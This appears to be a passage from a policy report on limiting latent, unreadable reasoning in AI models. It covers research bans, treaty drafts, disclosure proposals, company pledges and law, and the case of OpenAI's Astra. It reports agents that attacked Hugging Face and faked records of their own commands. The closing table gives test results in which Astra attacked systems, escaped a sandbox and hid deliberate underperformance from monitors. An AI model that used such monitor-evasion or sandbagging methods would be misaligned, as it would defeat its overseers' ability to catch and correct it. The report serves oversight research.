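| Generation | Extra unwritten steps with the new design | Visible to a test that can be off by 5 steps? | Cost of going back |
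|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | No | $10 million |
| Second | 3 | No | $200 million |
| Third | 6 | Yes | $1 billion |
| Fourth | 9 | Yes | $3 billion |

By the time the test shows a difference, going back costs 100 times as much as it did at the start. Whether to act before then depends on the probability p that the design is harmful, the benefit B that the company gives up if it drops a harmless design, and the later cost C of abandoning a harmful one. Acting early has the lower expected cost if

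(1 − p) × B < p × C, or p > B ÷ (B + C)

If B is $300 million and C is the $1 billion of the third generation, an early limit is worthwhile once p exceeds 23%. This calculation leaves out any damage that the first three generations do and the chance that the company refuses to go back, both of which strengthen the case for acting early. A temporary limit would give up less than the full $300 million.

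A company might find the trend sooner by training the new design at several sizes and checking whether unwritten reasoning grows faster with size than it does in the old design. It would need permission to build small models and some prototypes. The argument from trends therefore supports an early limit on scaling up, but it is a poor reason to forbid small experiments.

### The case against restricting research

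Much of what we know about the risk comes from people who trained or adapted small latent-reasoning models. A ban on small experiments would have prevented this work and done very little to protect the public, since a 124-million-parameter model that solves school mathematics problems can't sabotage a company.

Developers also use these methods to save memory, and interpretability researchers use them to test their tools. Whoever enforced a ban on only the harmful uses would have to judge a researcher's purpose, which is much harder to check than the size of a model.

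It is also late to keep the ideas secret. Meta's researchers described Coconut in 2024, and several groups have since published looped models and ways of converting ordinary ones. Mark and Scher (2025) recall in *Governing AI R&D* that physicists began withholding atomic research before governments required it. One unpublished result showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists had measured this wrongly and turned to heavy water instead. But most of the basic science behind the bomb was already public. The basic ideas behind latent reasoning are public too, and the valuable secret now is how to make it work at scale, which companies already have commercial reasons to withhold.

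Research bans also burden people whose work is far from anything they prohibit. A student who wants to study recurrent networks, which are decades older than today's language models, would have to work out whether a rule covered the project, and might choose another subject to be safe. Marcus (2026), who is worried about AI, accepts in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, but opposes a permanent ban by one country.

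### How MIRI would restrict research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted detailed restrictions on AI research. Its plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would have a coalition led by the United States and China ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for runs above 10²². MIRI published a short version, *Summary* (MIRI, 2026), in May 2026.

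The plan restricts research because better methods would undo a limit on computation. Past progress has cut the computation needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year. If that continued for five years, a permitted run of 10²⁴ operations could achieve what now takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶ (3⁵ × 10²⁴). Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer reduced the computation needed about sevenfold.

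Scher and colleagues would restrict work that significantly raises the abilities of general-purpose models towards superintelligence, or dramatically reduces the computation needed to build such models. They would also restrict research on better AI chips and on training methods that could evade monitoring. An international body would sort this work into "Controlled" research, which governments would monitor, and "Banned" research, which nobody could fund, supervise, teach or publish. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

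These criteria don't depend on whether people can read a model's reasoning. Cutting training computation by 7% to 18% with a looped design, as in *SMELT*, would probably not count as a dramatic saving. The restrictions would cover continuous thoughts that made a frontier model much more capable, but an unreadable design that brought no such gain could remain legal. MIRI's definition would therefore need changes before it could be used to limit latent reasoning.

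*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier draft on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, comes closer. It restricts any improvement to the methods used to create frontier models, including architectures, that makes AI more capable or efficient. That would cover much of the research on looping and continuous thoughts. However, it leaves out methods that don't change a trained model's parameters, so it would not cover the technique Zou and colleagues used to connect agents through shared caches, which needs no training.

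Scher and colleagues at MIRI call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", and accept that the restrictions may have to be somewhat broad within AI even if they do little damage to other fields. They leave it to the new body to draw the line between harmless and dangerous work and to move it as conditions change. They also want auditors inside some organisations whose projects are hard to distinguish from restricted research. In an online discussion of the plan, one drafter admitted that the team did not yet have good answers about the details.

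A reader in that discussion suggested some tests, such as requiring researchers to declare one narrow task, or banning any system that works well when copied into another field. The second test would ban far too much here, because looping is a general method and even a tiny looped model could fail. The reader also worried that a committee under pressure to loosen the rules could easily pretend to have drawn a good boundary.

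Even a clear boundary would be hard to enforce. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) called verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points. The written plan estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier development, so inspectors could interview many of them and track where they work. But top AI conferences attract about 70,000 people, and millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. The drafters concede that an effort with a few researchers and ordinary hardware might go unnoticed. Scher adds that watching people will no longer be enough if AI systems come to do most of the research.

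The plan allows up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. At half their maximum speed, these could perform 10²² operations in about two weeks. Training the smaller Ouro model took very roughly 2.6 × 10²³ operations, based on the common estimate of six operations per parameter for each training token, multiplied by four for the model's loops. Repeating that training on 16 chips would take about a year. Inspectors who count chips could therefore miss most small experiments with latent reasoning, but a hidden frontier run would need far more hardware.

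### Restricting publication in the United States

A law that banned papers on latent reasoning would probably conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Mark and Scher argue that classifying AI research as secret would be a "classic prior restraint", a government ban on speech before anyone hears it. American courts presume that such restraints are unconstitutional. To justify one, the government must show that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage.

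There are few precedents for meeting that standard. The government failed to meet it in 1971, when it tried to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 it persuaded a district court to block a magazine article about the design of the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material, and no higher court ruled on it. Mark and Scher point out that the government had direct evidence of what nuclear weapons can do, and think that a restraint on AI research would also need hard evidence. A paper on continuous thoughts looks like a much weaker case for restraint than a bomb design. The paper would lead to damage only if a developer made the method work at scale and the resulting model misbehaved without anyone stopping it.

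It is less clear whether the First Amendment protects code. In a 1990s dispute over export controls on encryption, courts gave some protection to an academic's source code because he used it to communicate ideas, but the Supreme Court never heard the case. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model, which people write and discuss, but not the model's weights. They think the government could require a licence to release a model if the law set clear standards and prompt deadlines, allowed appeals to the courts and made the government justify any refusal.

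Other legal scholars draw compatible distinctions. Sunstein (2024) says in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment* that restrictions on AI might raise serious constitutional issues when they affect human speakers, writers, listeners or readers. Peter Salib argues that an AI model's outputs are not themselves protected speech, and that courts apply the First Amendment less strictly to rules on tools that help people speak. On this view, courts would be less strict about a cap on a model's depth, which regulates a tool, than about a ban on papers about depth, which regulates what people may say to each other.

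This legal analysis calls for some caution. Aaron Scher, who wrote the study with Mark, works at MIRI, and MIRI's *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* describes it as a mentored project outside the team's expertise and a starting point for further work. But the study's main conclusion about publication is more credible because it is unfavorable to MIRI's own plan.

Governments and scientists can discourage research without banning it. Scher cites the American government's 2014 pause in its funding for gain-of-function research, experiments that can make pathogens more dangerous, and stresses that the research itself was not banned. He also mentions the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on precautions for work with recombinant DNA. A funding pause on latent reasoning would mostly affect universities, which do the smallest experiments, and would have little effect on companies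 that pay for their own research. An agreement among researchers not to scale up certain designs would be better targeted, if company researchers joined it.

### Exempting small models and supervised safety research

A compromise rule could permit publication and small models, allow larger latent-reasoning models only for supervised safety research, and ban latent reasoning in frontier training and use. The *Tentative Draft* already contains suitable procedures. Training runs below 10²² operations need no approval. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers submit their plans and code to an international agency. The run is approved if the agency does not respond within 30 days, although the agency can extend that period. Its council can also vote by a two-thirds majority to allow exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations.

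The table applies those thresholds to designs described earlier. The figures are rough estimates, calculated the same way as for Ouro. They assume that GPT-2 was trained on 100 billion tokens and that the coding model runs all its layers twice.

| Case | Training operations | Result under the middle rule |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut on the smallest GPT-2 | Below 10²⁰ | Exempt |
| Smaller Ouro model | 2.6 × 10²³ | Allowed only as supervised safety research |
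| Coding model with 7 billion parameters and two loops | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | Banned without a special exception |
| Frontier model converted to latent reasoning with a little extra training | 10²¹ for the conversion, far above 10²⁴ in total | Exempt or banned, depending on what counts |
| Agents that share caches without further training | None added | Outside any rule on training |

These thresholds are too strict for a rule about latent reasoning. The smaller Ouro model has only 1.4 billion parameters, and researchers have learned a lot from it. Raising the lower threshold to 10²⁴ would exempt both Ouro models, and the threshold would still be well below DeepSeek-R1, which Scher and colleagues put at about 4 × 10²⁴. The ban would then apply above 10²⁴, with supervised research as the only exception.

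The converted model is a more serious problem, because a rule that counted only the extra training would let a company give its best model latent reasoning and call the project a small experiment. The rule should count all the computation that went into the model, including its original training. The agents with shared caches need a separate limit on use, because they involve no training that a regulator could count.

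A fixed threshold would also exempt more capable models each year as training methods improve. Redwood Research proposes a moving threshold, set by the best public models of six months earlier. This works for disclosure, but as an exemption it would have the same weakness, since models below the frontier also become more capable. A regulator who wants exempt models to remain harmless would have to lower the threshold regularly or base it on what the models can do.

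A company could abuse the exemption for safety research by presenting an ordinary product prototype as a study of monitoring. A regulator could require the company to state in advance what it will measure, keep the model isolated, publish the results and not use the model for any other work. These conditions would stop the company from profiting directly from the model, but it could still learn how to make latent reasoning work at scale, which may be the most valuable result of the project. That knowledge would be hard to exploit while the ban on frontier training held, so the company would have a strong reason to lobby for the ban's removal. Requiring an independent group to do the largest experiments would reduce this problem, if the group could get enough computing power.

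The rule would also have to cover designs that companies scaled up before it took effect. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, relays a report by *The Information* that OpenAI had already built Astra with a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. A limit on prototypes would come too late for a company in that position, so only limits on further training and use could still change what it does.

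## Disclosure, company pledges, law and treaty

After deciding what a limit covers and when it applies, drafters must choose an instrument. The lightest is to have companies report what they are building, and the heaviest is an agreement between states. Heavier instruments can hold under a higher monitorability tax because companies have less to gain by breaking them, but they take longer to agree and need closer inspection. So far, nearly all the instruments in place are light ones.

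### Redwood Research's disclosure proposal

Redwood Research's proposal of September 2026 would not forbid any design. It covers general-purpose models near the frontier, including internal prototypes, and asks companies to do three things:

- **Report depth.** A company would publish the highest opaque serial depth among its covered models that get more than trivial use, and the depth of the models its staff use most. It would also publish its method and apply it to open-weight models for comparison.
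- **Share evidence about monitorability.** About every six months, outside experts would see the company's unredacted test results, judge whether the company had described them accurately and run experiments of their own. They would publish their findings with trade secrets removed. A new design that made a model much deeper could trigger an extra review.
- **Publish a policy.** The company would explain which designs it considers suspect, which test results would clear them and how it weighs performance against monitorability. It would have to announce any later change.

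Secrecy about architecture makes a company's depth figures hard to check, because an outsider who can only use a model learns little about its design. Long delays between tokens might suggest looping, but a larger model or slower hardware would cause similar delays. Redwood Research thinks a third party could verify the figures without seeing the architecture, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false statements.

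This works best when many people know the truth. Suppose k employees know that a figure is false, and each would report it with probability q, independently of the others:

chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − q)^k

If q is 5%, the chance is about 79% with 30 such employees and 23% with five. Many people usually know the design of a company's main model, but only a handful may know how many loops an unannounced prototype runs. Employees also don't decide independently. They may own shares in the company and fear the same lawsuits, so one strict confidentiality agreement could keep all 30 quiet. The method therefore depends on legal protection for whistleblowers. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, a podcast transcript from after the November 2026 elections, lists this protection among the AI measures that might win very large majorities in the US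 Congress.

Interviews are also better at exposing a false account of a model's design than at detecting a later change in how the company runs it. A company could truthfully report four loops in March and raise the number to 12 in April. To catch that, someone would need regular access to records of how the model runs, or at least repeated interviews with the staff who operate it.

Companies will object that disclosure gives rivals valuable information. Redwood Research accepts that its proposal reveals some intellectual property but thinks the public interest justifies this. The loss need not be large. A rival who reads "Our deepest model is 1.8 times as deep as this public one" learns that the company has not adopted long chains of continuous thoughts, but very little about how to copy its model.

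Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a deeper objection, worrying that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because they rarely make structured claims about risk that someone could show to be true or false. Depth avoids much of this problem because a company's figure is either right or wrong under a stated method, whereas a claim such as "Our new model is as easy to monitor as the last one" is much harder to check. The proposal would let outside experts see the evidence and add to it, which is more useful than having them certify a vague conclusion.

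### Indicators for system cards

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Guest, 2026), presented at an International Conference on Machine Learning workshop in July, proposed disclosures that would fit into the system cards companies already publish. Developers would give qualified outsiders access to raw chains of thought and report four indicators: naturalness, faithfulness, detection and uplift. A November update under the same title (Davies and Bearman, 2026) added details of the model's basic architecture to the proposed disclosures, because a looped model can write a normal-looking chain of thought while depending on it less.

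The indicators were chosen from 21 candidates, each scored from 1 to 5 on five criteria, including whether an outsider could check the result without trusting the developer. The table gives those scores and the marks from the updated audit, which were the same for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

| Indicator | What the developer provides | Ease of outside checking (out of 5) | Current disclosure |
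|---|---|---|---|
| Access and architecture | Raw chains of thought and design details, for qualified outsiders | 5 for access, 3 for architecture | Partial |
| Naturalness | Average legibility of the reasoning, from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow) | 4 | Partial |
| Faithfulness | Results of several tests, such as whether rewording the reasoning lowers performance | 4 | Partial |
| Detection | Share of harmful behaviour that the monitoring system misses | 3 | Partial |
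| Uplift | Monitor's performance with actions alone, reasoning alone and both | 2 | Full |

Uplift is the only indicator that all three companies report in full, but it is also the hardest for outsiders to check, partly because they can't repeat the measurement without access to the raw reasoning. Davies and Bearman therefore treat access as a precondition for verifying everything else, and recommend that evaluators inside the companies, or an independent verification body, repeat their audit. The scores are rough, since the researchers assigned them by judgement and defined only the two ends of the scale.

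The companies also measure the same things differently, so their results are hard to compare. Davies and Bearman complain about this but do not prescribe particular tests, partly to leave room for better methods and partly because companies could optimise their models for a fixed test. A company could allow for both comparison and better methods by reporting one fixed test alongside whichever newer tests it prefers.

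More seriously, the indicators leave out whether the monitor is running. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has said that its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July, had it been switched on for that work. This largely answers the earlier question of why nobody stopped them. A company could have reported excellent scores on every indicator that month with no monitor watching those agents. Davies and Bearman do want companies to disclose important differences between the monitor they test and the one they use, but they put coverage outside the scope of their framework. A disclosure rule should require companies to report coverage, for instance as the share of agent activity that a monitor checks in real time.

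They also leave out the causes of declining monitorability. Information about training pressure on the chain of thought got the highest possible score for how much it would reveal but the lowest for how easily outsiders could check it, and companies regard such details as highly sensitive. Redwood Research's reviews would cover training methods as well as architectures, so the two proposals work better together than alone.

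The main objection to disclosure is that a company can report a decline in monitorability and release the model anyway. OpenAI did this with Astra, whose system card described a substantial decline. Davies and Bearman concede that the resulting criticism did not stop the release, and that reputational pressure alone may not be enough. They reply that others can act only on problems they know about, and that companies may find it easier to keep models readable if they can see rivals doing the same. Disclosure is therefore a good basis for a limit, but doesn't replace one.

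### What companies have promised

The industry's main shared statement comes from the Frontier Model Forum, a body that the leading American AI companies set up to work on safety. In January 2026, it published four norms in *Issue Brief: Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026). The Forum says developers should publish evaluations of monitorability and treat monitorability as a key safety feature. "All else equal", they should also avoid training the chain of thought to look nice and, until interpretability tools offer similar insight, prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long sequences of steps.

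This is stronger than the 2025 position paper, in which Korbak and colleagues only asked developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability. But "all else equal" is a large qualification, because companies would adopt latent reasoning to make a model better or cheaper, and the condition would then not be met. The Frontier Model Forum goes slightly further in one example, where a developer rejects a change that would make a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible. It doesn't address the harder case of a large gain in capability and a moderate loss of legibility. It also warns that other considerations may override its recommendations, and it names nobody to check whether companies follow them.

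The companies' documents contain similarly soft promises. OpenAI aims not to grade chains of thought during reinforcement learning. According to Davies and Bearman, it was also the first company to report uplift in a standard system card, for GPT-5.4 Thinking. However, 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) points out that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

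Anthropic and Google DeepMind have said more about outside access, and Davies and Bearman quote both. In October 2026, Anthropic said it would "generally seek" to share information about architectures with external evaluators if that information was highly relevant to a risk assessment, but warned of leaks. Google DeepMind says in its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon that it may grant access to raw chains of thought if this is proportionate to a specific purpose. Developers have already shared internal models and their raw reasoning under agreed terms in a pilot study by METR.

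None of these statements commits a company to keeping its next architecture readable. A useful pledge would be specific enough for someone to notice a breach. For example, a company could promise not to train any model above a stated size with continuous thoughts, and not to exceed twice the depth of a named public model without outside review. It could make the promise conditional on major rivals doing the same, as long as it said who would decide whether they had.

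Companies can already make some sacrifices for safety. Amodei said in November that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, Common Dreams reports. Such a delay ends after a few weeks, but a pledge to give up a better architecture puts every model the company releases at a disadvantage until the pledge ends.

### When a joint pledge might break competition law

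Companies that promise each other not to use a cheaper technology also risk breaking competition law. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a good motive alone is not a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional association had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court ruled that the association could not justify the restraint by claiming that competition was dangerous.

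European competition law also covers agreements about technology. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. That agreement held back a technology that would have benefited the public, while a pledge to keep AI reasoning readable would be meant to protect the public. European law can exempt agreements whose benefits outweigh the harm to competition, and American courts usually weigh the effects of technical standards instead of condemning them outright. Still, nobody has tested a pledge like this in court, and a company's lawyers might reasonably advise against signing one.

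Each company can reduce the legal risk by making its own public promise and deciding separately whether to keep it. An independent evaluator can collect sensitive information without passing it to rivals. The Forum's loose wording leaves the decision to each company, which makes it legally safer but also weak. A government could remove most of the problem by imposing the limit itself or by passing a narrow exemption for agreements on monitorability.

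### Whether any law mentions readable reasoning

As of early December 2026, no statute in the United States or the European Union appears to require readable reasoning or restrict latent reasoning, and no bill before Congress appears to be aimed at either. The closest official text is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter mentions transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning as an example of an emerging safety measure. Companies can voluntarily sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, but the code does not require them to adopt this measure.

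The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) points out that this threshold ignores computation used when the model runs. In his example, an ability might take 10²⁶ training operations in one design but only 10²⁴ in another that computes for longer on each answer. Extra loops and continuous thoughts also add computation when the model runs, so a model could do far more unwritten reasoning without getting closer to the threshold. Ansari finds the same gap in the United Kingdom's emerging, non-statutory rules.

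The ban in the strictest American bill doesn't depend on readability either. Companies that broke it could face dissolution, and individuals up to 20 years in prison. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's official summary of the bill, defines superintelligence by what a system can do, such as matching or exceeding human cognition across a broad range of tasks. Under this definition, the bill would ban a superintelligent model even if its reasoning were perfectly readable, and once the bill's temporary pause ended, it could allow a less capable model that reasoned entirely in continuous thoughts. But the bill would also create a federal agency to set rules for advanced models and review them, and the agency might require monitorability for approval.

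Several other American proposals could carry a rule on latent reasoning without mentioning it now:

- A bill from four senators of both parties would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure by certain AI companies, as Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, reports. Indicators of monitorability would fit naturally into such disclosures.
- Representative Ted Lieu's bill would have companies report incidents to the government and prepare responses ranging from a slowdown to a full shutdown, according to Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026). A monitor that failed to notice an attack could count as an incident.
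- A leaked draft from Anthropic would let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and inadequate safeguards, relying on an independent evaluator's assessment. A court could treat a loss of monitorability as evidence that the safeguards were inadequate.
- Amodei's outline of 30 November includes evaluators with "employee-like access" to companies, mandatory safety thresholds and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successor, Common Dreams reports. Evaluators with that much access could inspect an architecture directly.

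Weak federal disclosure rules could also do some harm. Anthropic's draft would override state laws in areas such as reporting on tests and incidents. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, argues that the draft does not offer the very strong national standard that Anthropic itself says should come first. If Congress passed a disclosure law that did not cover monitorability but overrode state rules on it, no state could fill the gap.

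The most specific suggestion for a law on readable reasoning comes from Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, two safety researchers at Google DeepMind, in a September 2026 essay for the company's new DeepMind Institute. As Cadena 3's *Google DeepMind inaugura un instituto para ampliar el debate* describes it, developers and regulators could cap opaque serial depth, a design-based limit, or developers could be required to prove that a less transparent system is just as easy to monitor, an outcome-based one. The essay is not company policy, since the institute expects its contributors to disagree, but it shows that researchers at a leading developer are willing to discuss regulating its architectures.

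In another essay in the collection, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposes an American-led standards body that could be used to check compliance. Developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Passing the tests could later become a condition of using a frontier model in the United States. The body would keep some tests secret so that companies could not prepare for them. This secrecy would suit tests of monitorability, but reviewers would be under pressure to approve a model that was already finished. Amodei's proposed assessment before training would allow an earlier decision.

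A common objection to legislation is that it could lock in today's architectures long after the evidence had changed. Putting the burden of proof on developers would largely meet this objection, because they could use better interpretability tools to show that a new design is acceptable, without needing a new law. Congress could also set only the aim and have an agency update the depth cap and the tests. In *Suspicious Minds*, Winter (2026) makes the legal case for acting, arguing that AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability and that advances in capability must not reduce scrutiny.

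A strong law is unlikely in the near future. After the November elections, Democrats will have 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate and at least 250 of the 435 in the House, according to 80,000 Hours. If they all voted together, they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. To override a veto from President Trump, who opposes binding AI regulation, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. A requirement to report monitorability has a much better chance of passing than a ban on an architecture, particularly if Congress attaches the requirement to a bill that has to pass.

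### Coordination from one company to many countries

In 2025, when frontier models still reasoned mostly in text, Delaney and colleagues set out the options for coordination. The least restrictive is a voluntary agreement between companies, which could be enough if the monitorability tax were fairly low. If the tax were higher, a government could require readable reasoning from all sufficiently advanced models, or refuse to buy models without it. Governments would need an international agreement if they feared that development would move abroad or that their own companies would fall behind.

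Nobody knows how high the tax will be. In an informal 2025 survey of people working on technical AI safety, the typical respondent expected latent reasoning to make models about ten times as efficient by the time AI matches people at most tasks, but answers varied very widely. If a readable model cost ten times as much for the same performance, the tax would be 900%. In the earlier invented example, a limit was no longer worthwhile once the tax exceeded 60%, so justifying one at 900% would require a much higher estimate of the danger. Someone involved in the survey guessed that readable models would probably be unable to compete if latent reasoning made models more than about three times as efficient, which corresponds to a tax of 200%.

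The losses from forgoing looping have so far been measured only for modest amounts of it, and they are small enough that a pledge or a domestic rule might survive them. A promise not to use long chains of continuous thoughts is easy to keep while nobody has publicly made them work at scale, but it will be hard to keep if someone succeeds. Before then, companies and governments could set up ways to check that the promise is kept.

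Delaney and colleagues recommend preparations that make sense however large the monitorability tax turns out to be. Developers would publish monitorability results in their system cards. Governments would build the means to verify compliance before they had a rule to enforce. Outside researchers would develop ways to monitor and control new architectures in case the effort to preserve readable ones failed.

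An international agreement would require both the United States and China to accept that monitoring chains of thought is important for safety and in their own interest. Galetti argued in September that the two countries were running out of time to protect themselves, and welcomed their plans for a channel to discuss AI concerns. Later that month they agreed to such a channel and a continuing dialogue, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). They could raise the subject there, but inspecting each other's models would require much more than a dialogue.

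Inspection would be the weak point of a treaty. Ansari rated 20 methods of governing AI models while they run, including chain-of-thought monitoring. Companies already use the basic technology for 15 of them commercially, but none of the 20 is adequate against a capable state that runs a model itself and wants to cheat. Such a state could show inspectors a model with readable reasoning and use a different one. MIRI's plan tries to get around this by counting chips, which would make a large training run hard to hide. But inspectors can't tell from a chip count how the model on those chips reasons, so they would also need access to software and staff.

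The incentives are somewhat better than in an ordinary arms race. A state that secretly adopted latent reasoning would carry part of the risk itself, because it would be less able to oversee its own models. It might still accept that risk for a large military or economic advantage, especially if it believed the other side was cheating.

A treaty that collapsed could leave the world worse off than no treaty. If companies kept their models readable for a few years while their computing power grew, they might all apply that power to latent reasoning as soon as the agreement ended, and capabilities could jump. But those years would also let researchers study models they could still partly read, and use those models for safety work. An agreement that loosened its caps in stages would reduce the danger of a jump, provided the parties stayed in it until the later stages.

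### Rivals who do not sign

Any measure short of a worldwide treaty leaves out someone who can gain by ignoring it. 80,000 Hours notes that a company that holds back can lose customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. Olson, in *Altman's Opaque AI Is creating a new security dilemma*, argues that OpenAI has already started a race by selling AI with a less readable kind of reasoning. If she is right, a pledge would now require companies to give up something a rival already sells, which is harder to secure than an agreement not to start.

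A domestic law can reach foreign companies that want to sell in the country. The United States or the European Union could apply the same rule to every frontier model offered to their businesses, wherever the developer trained it. This would protect compliant companies at home from rivals whose models reason unreadably, but it would not protect their sales elsewhere or stop a foreign government from using such a model. Whether that is tolerable again depends on how much efficiency is lost by keeping reasoning readable. If latent reasoning saved 10%, few buyers would choose a supplier for that reason alone, but other countries would find a tenfold saving hard to ignore.

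Several Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models, which makes their architectures the easiest to verify. Anyone can download such a model, calculate its depth and count its loops without interviewing staff or getting the developer's permission. American companies that keep their designs secret are the hardest to check. A depth cap could therefore start with public figures for open-weight models and use them as the reference for other developers.

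Limits are much harder to enforce on open-weight models. Anyone with a copy can add loops, train the model to use continuous thoughts or connect several copies through shared caches, and the original developer can't prevent it. Ansari notes that further training can remove safeguards built into a model, though controls on the platform that runs it may survive. A government could make large cloud companies enforce a limit on the models they host, but that would not affect people running smaller models on their own hardware.

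Those smaller models are less urgent as long as they remain well behind the frontier, because a limit on the few companies with the most capable models would still cover most of the systems able to carry out serious sabotage. That would change if a frontier developer stayed outside the agreement and published its weights. Its users could then take a model as capable as any of the signatories' models and convert it to reasoning that humans cannot read.

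## Applying the proposed rules to OpenAI's Astra

Most of the examples so far used invented layer counts and miss rates, so the result of applying each rule was clear. OpenAI has published many test results for Astra, but no layer count, loop count or depth figure. Applying the proposed rules to Astra therefore means relying on a leak, a few posts by OpenAI staff and the company's safety documents.

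### The leak and OpenAI's replies

The Information broke the story on 1 September 2026, two days before the model's release, in *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*. Citing one unnamed person with knowledge of Astra's development, the article reported that the model uses recurrent depth, running the same text through some of its layers several times. The article was milder than many reactions to it, saying that the loss of visible reasoning wasn't necessarily a significant issue with Astra itself, but that people inside and outside OpenAI worried about what would happen if developers pushed the technique further. According to Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı*, a Turkish report that relays TechCrunch's account, the article also said that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had discussed the technique.

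Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote that the news, if true, might be the worst single development for AI safety so far. Hashim reports that Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027* responded with expletives. Greenblatt was most worried that OpenAI would scale up the technique until a model reasoned almost entirely in internal states. He had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, in which agents faked records of their own commands. He argued that with extensive latent reasoning, those agents could have constructed an elaborate false account without leaving any trace of planning it.

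Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called readable reasoning too fragile to be a backstop for long-term safety. In response, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agreed that it was fragile but thought it "insane" to remove the "rickety scaffolding" before anyone had something better.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied about four hours after the story appeared. He said he wanted to prevent confused reporting from starting a race towards models that nobody can monitor. He wrote that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". *Astra Is Hard To Monitor* records that Thomas Larsen, a colleague of Kokotajlo's, had called the report "very bad if true" but soon called the clarification "great news". Kokotajlo thanked Pachocki for keeping the depth low but still worried about the direction, and urged him to help set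 up an industry-wide standard with proper technical specifications.

Pachocki did not say whether Astra loops its layers. When Hashim's publication asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it back to Pachocki's post. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping, which comes close to confirming that Astra uses it. But Achiam said he would neither confirm nor deny the report. Tomek Korbak, lead author of the 2025 position paper and now at OpenAI, wrote that the day a frontier lab trained a frontier-scale "recurrent (or otherwise unmonitorable)" model would be one of the darkest in the current AI era, and that this day had not come. If Astra does loop its layers, Korbak must have meant something much stronger by "recurrent" than the word meant in the leak.

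| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| Astra uses recurrent depth | One unnamed person, through The Information; Pachocki did not deny it |
| Its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki, without figures or a method |
| It does not reason in neuralese | Named OpenAI staff |
| It is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's published tests, with partial support from the UK AI Security Institute |
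| Architecture did not cause the decline | Named OpenAI staff, without a published comparison |

According to Kahn, Pachocki promised to give more details of the architecture later. On 9 September, Raschka (2026) still called the available information "architecture rumors" in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*. No loop count or depth figure seems to have been published by early December.

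### What OpenAI's tests found

OpenAI says much more about monitorability. Its safety overview reports a decrease in monitorability relative to Sol, but doesn't mention recurrence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls the decrease "substantial", as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports. The system card compares monitors that read only the chain of thought with monitors that also see the model's actions. OpenAI uses the second kind in practice.

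| Instruction to Astra | Monitor reading only the chain of thought | Monitor that also sees actions |
|---|---|---|
| Attack a decoy storage system, knowing that a monitor reads the reasoning | Missed some attacks | Caught every attack |
| Escape a sandbox during a coding task, unnoticed | Missed some escapes, especially when Astra reasoned briefly | Astra never evaded it |
| Underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge, and hide it | Caught fewer than 11% of cases | Caught almost none |
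| Underperform on coding tasks, and hide it | Caught none | Caught 2.1% |

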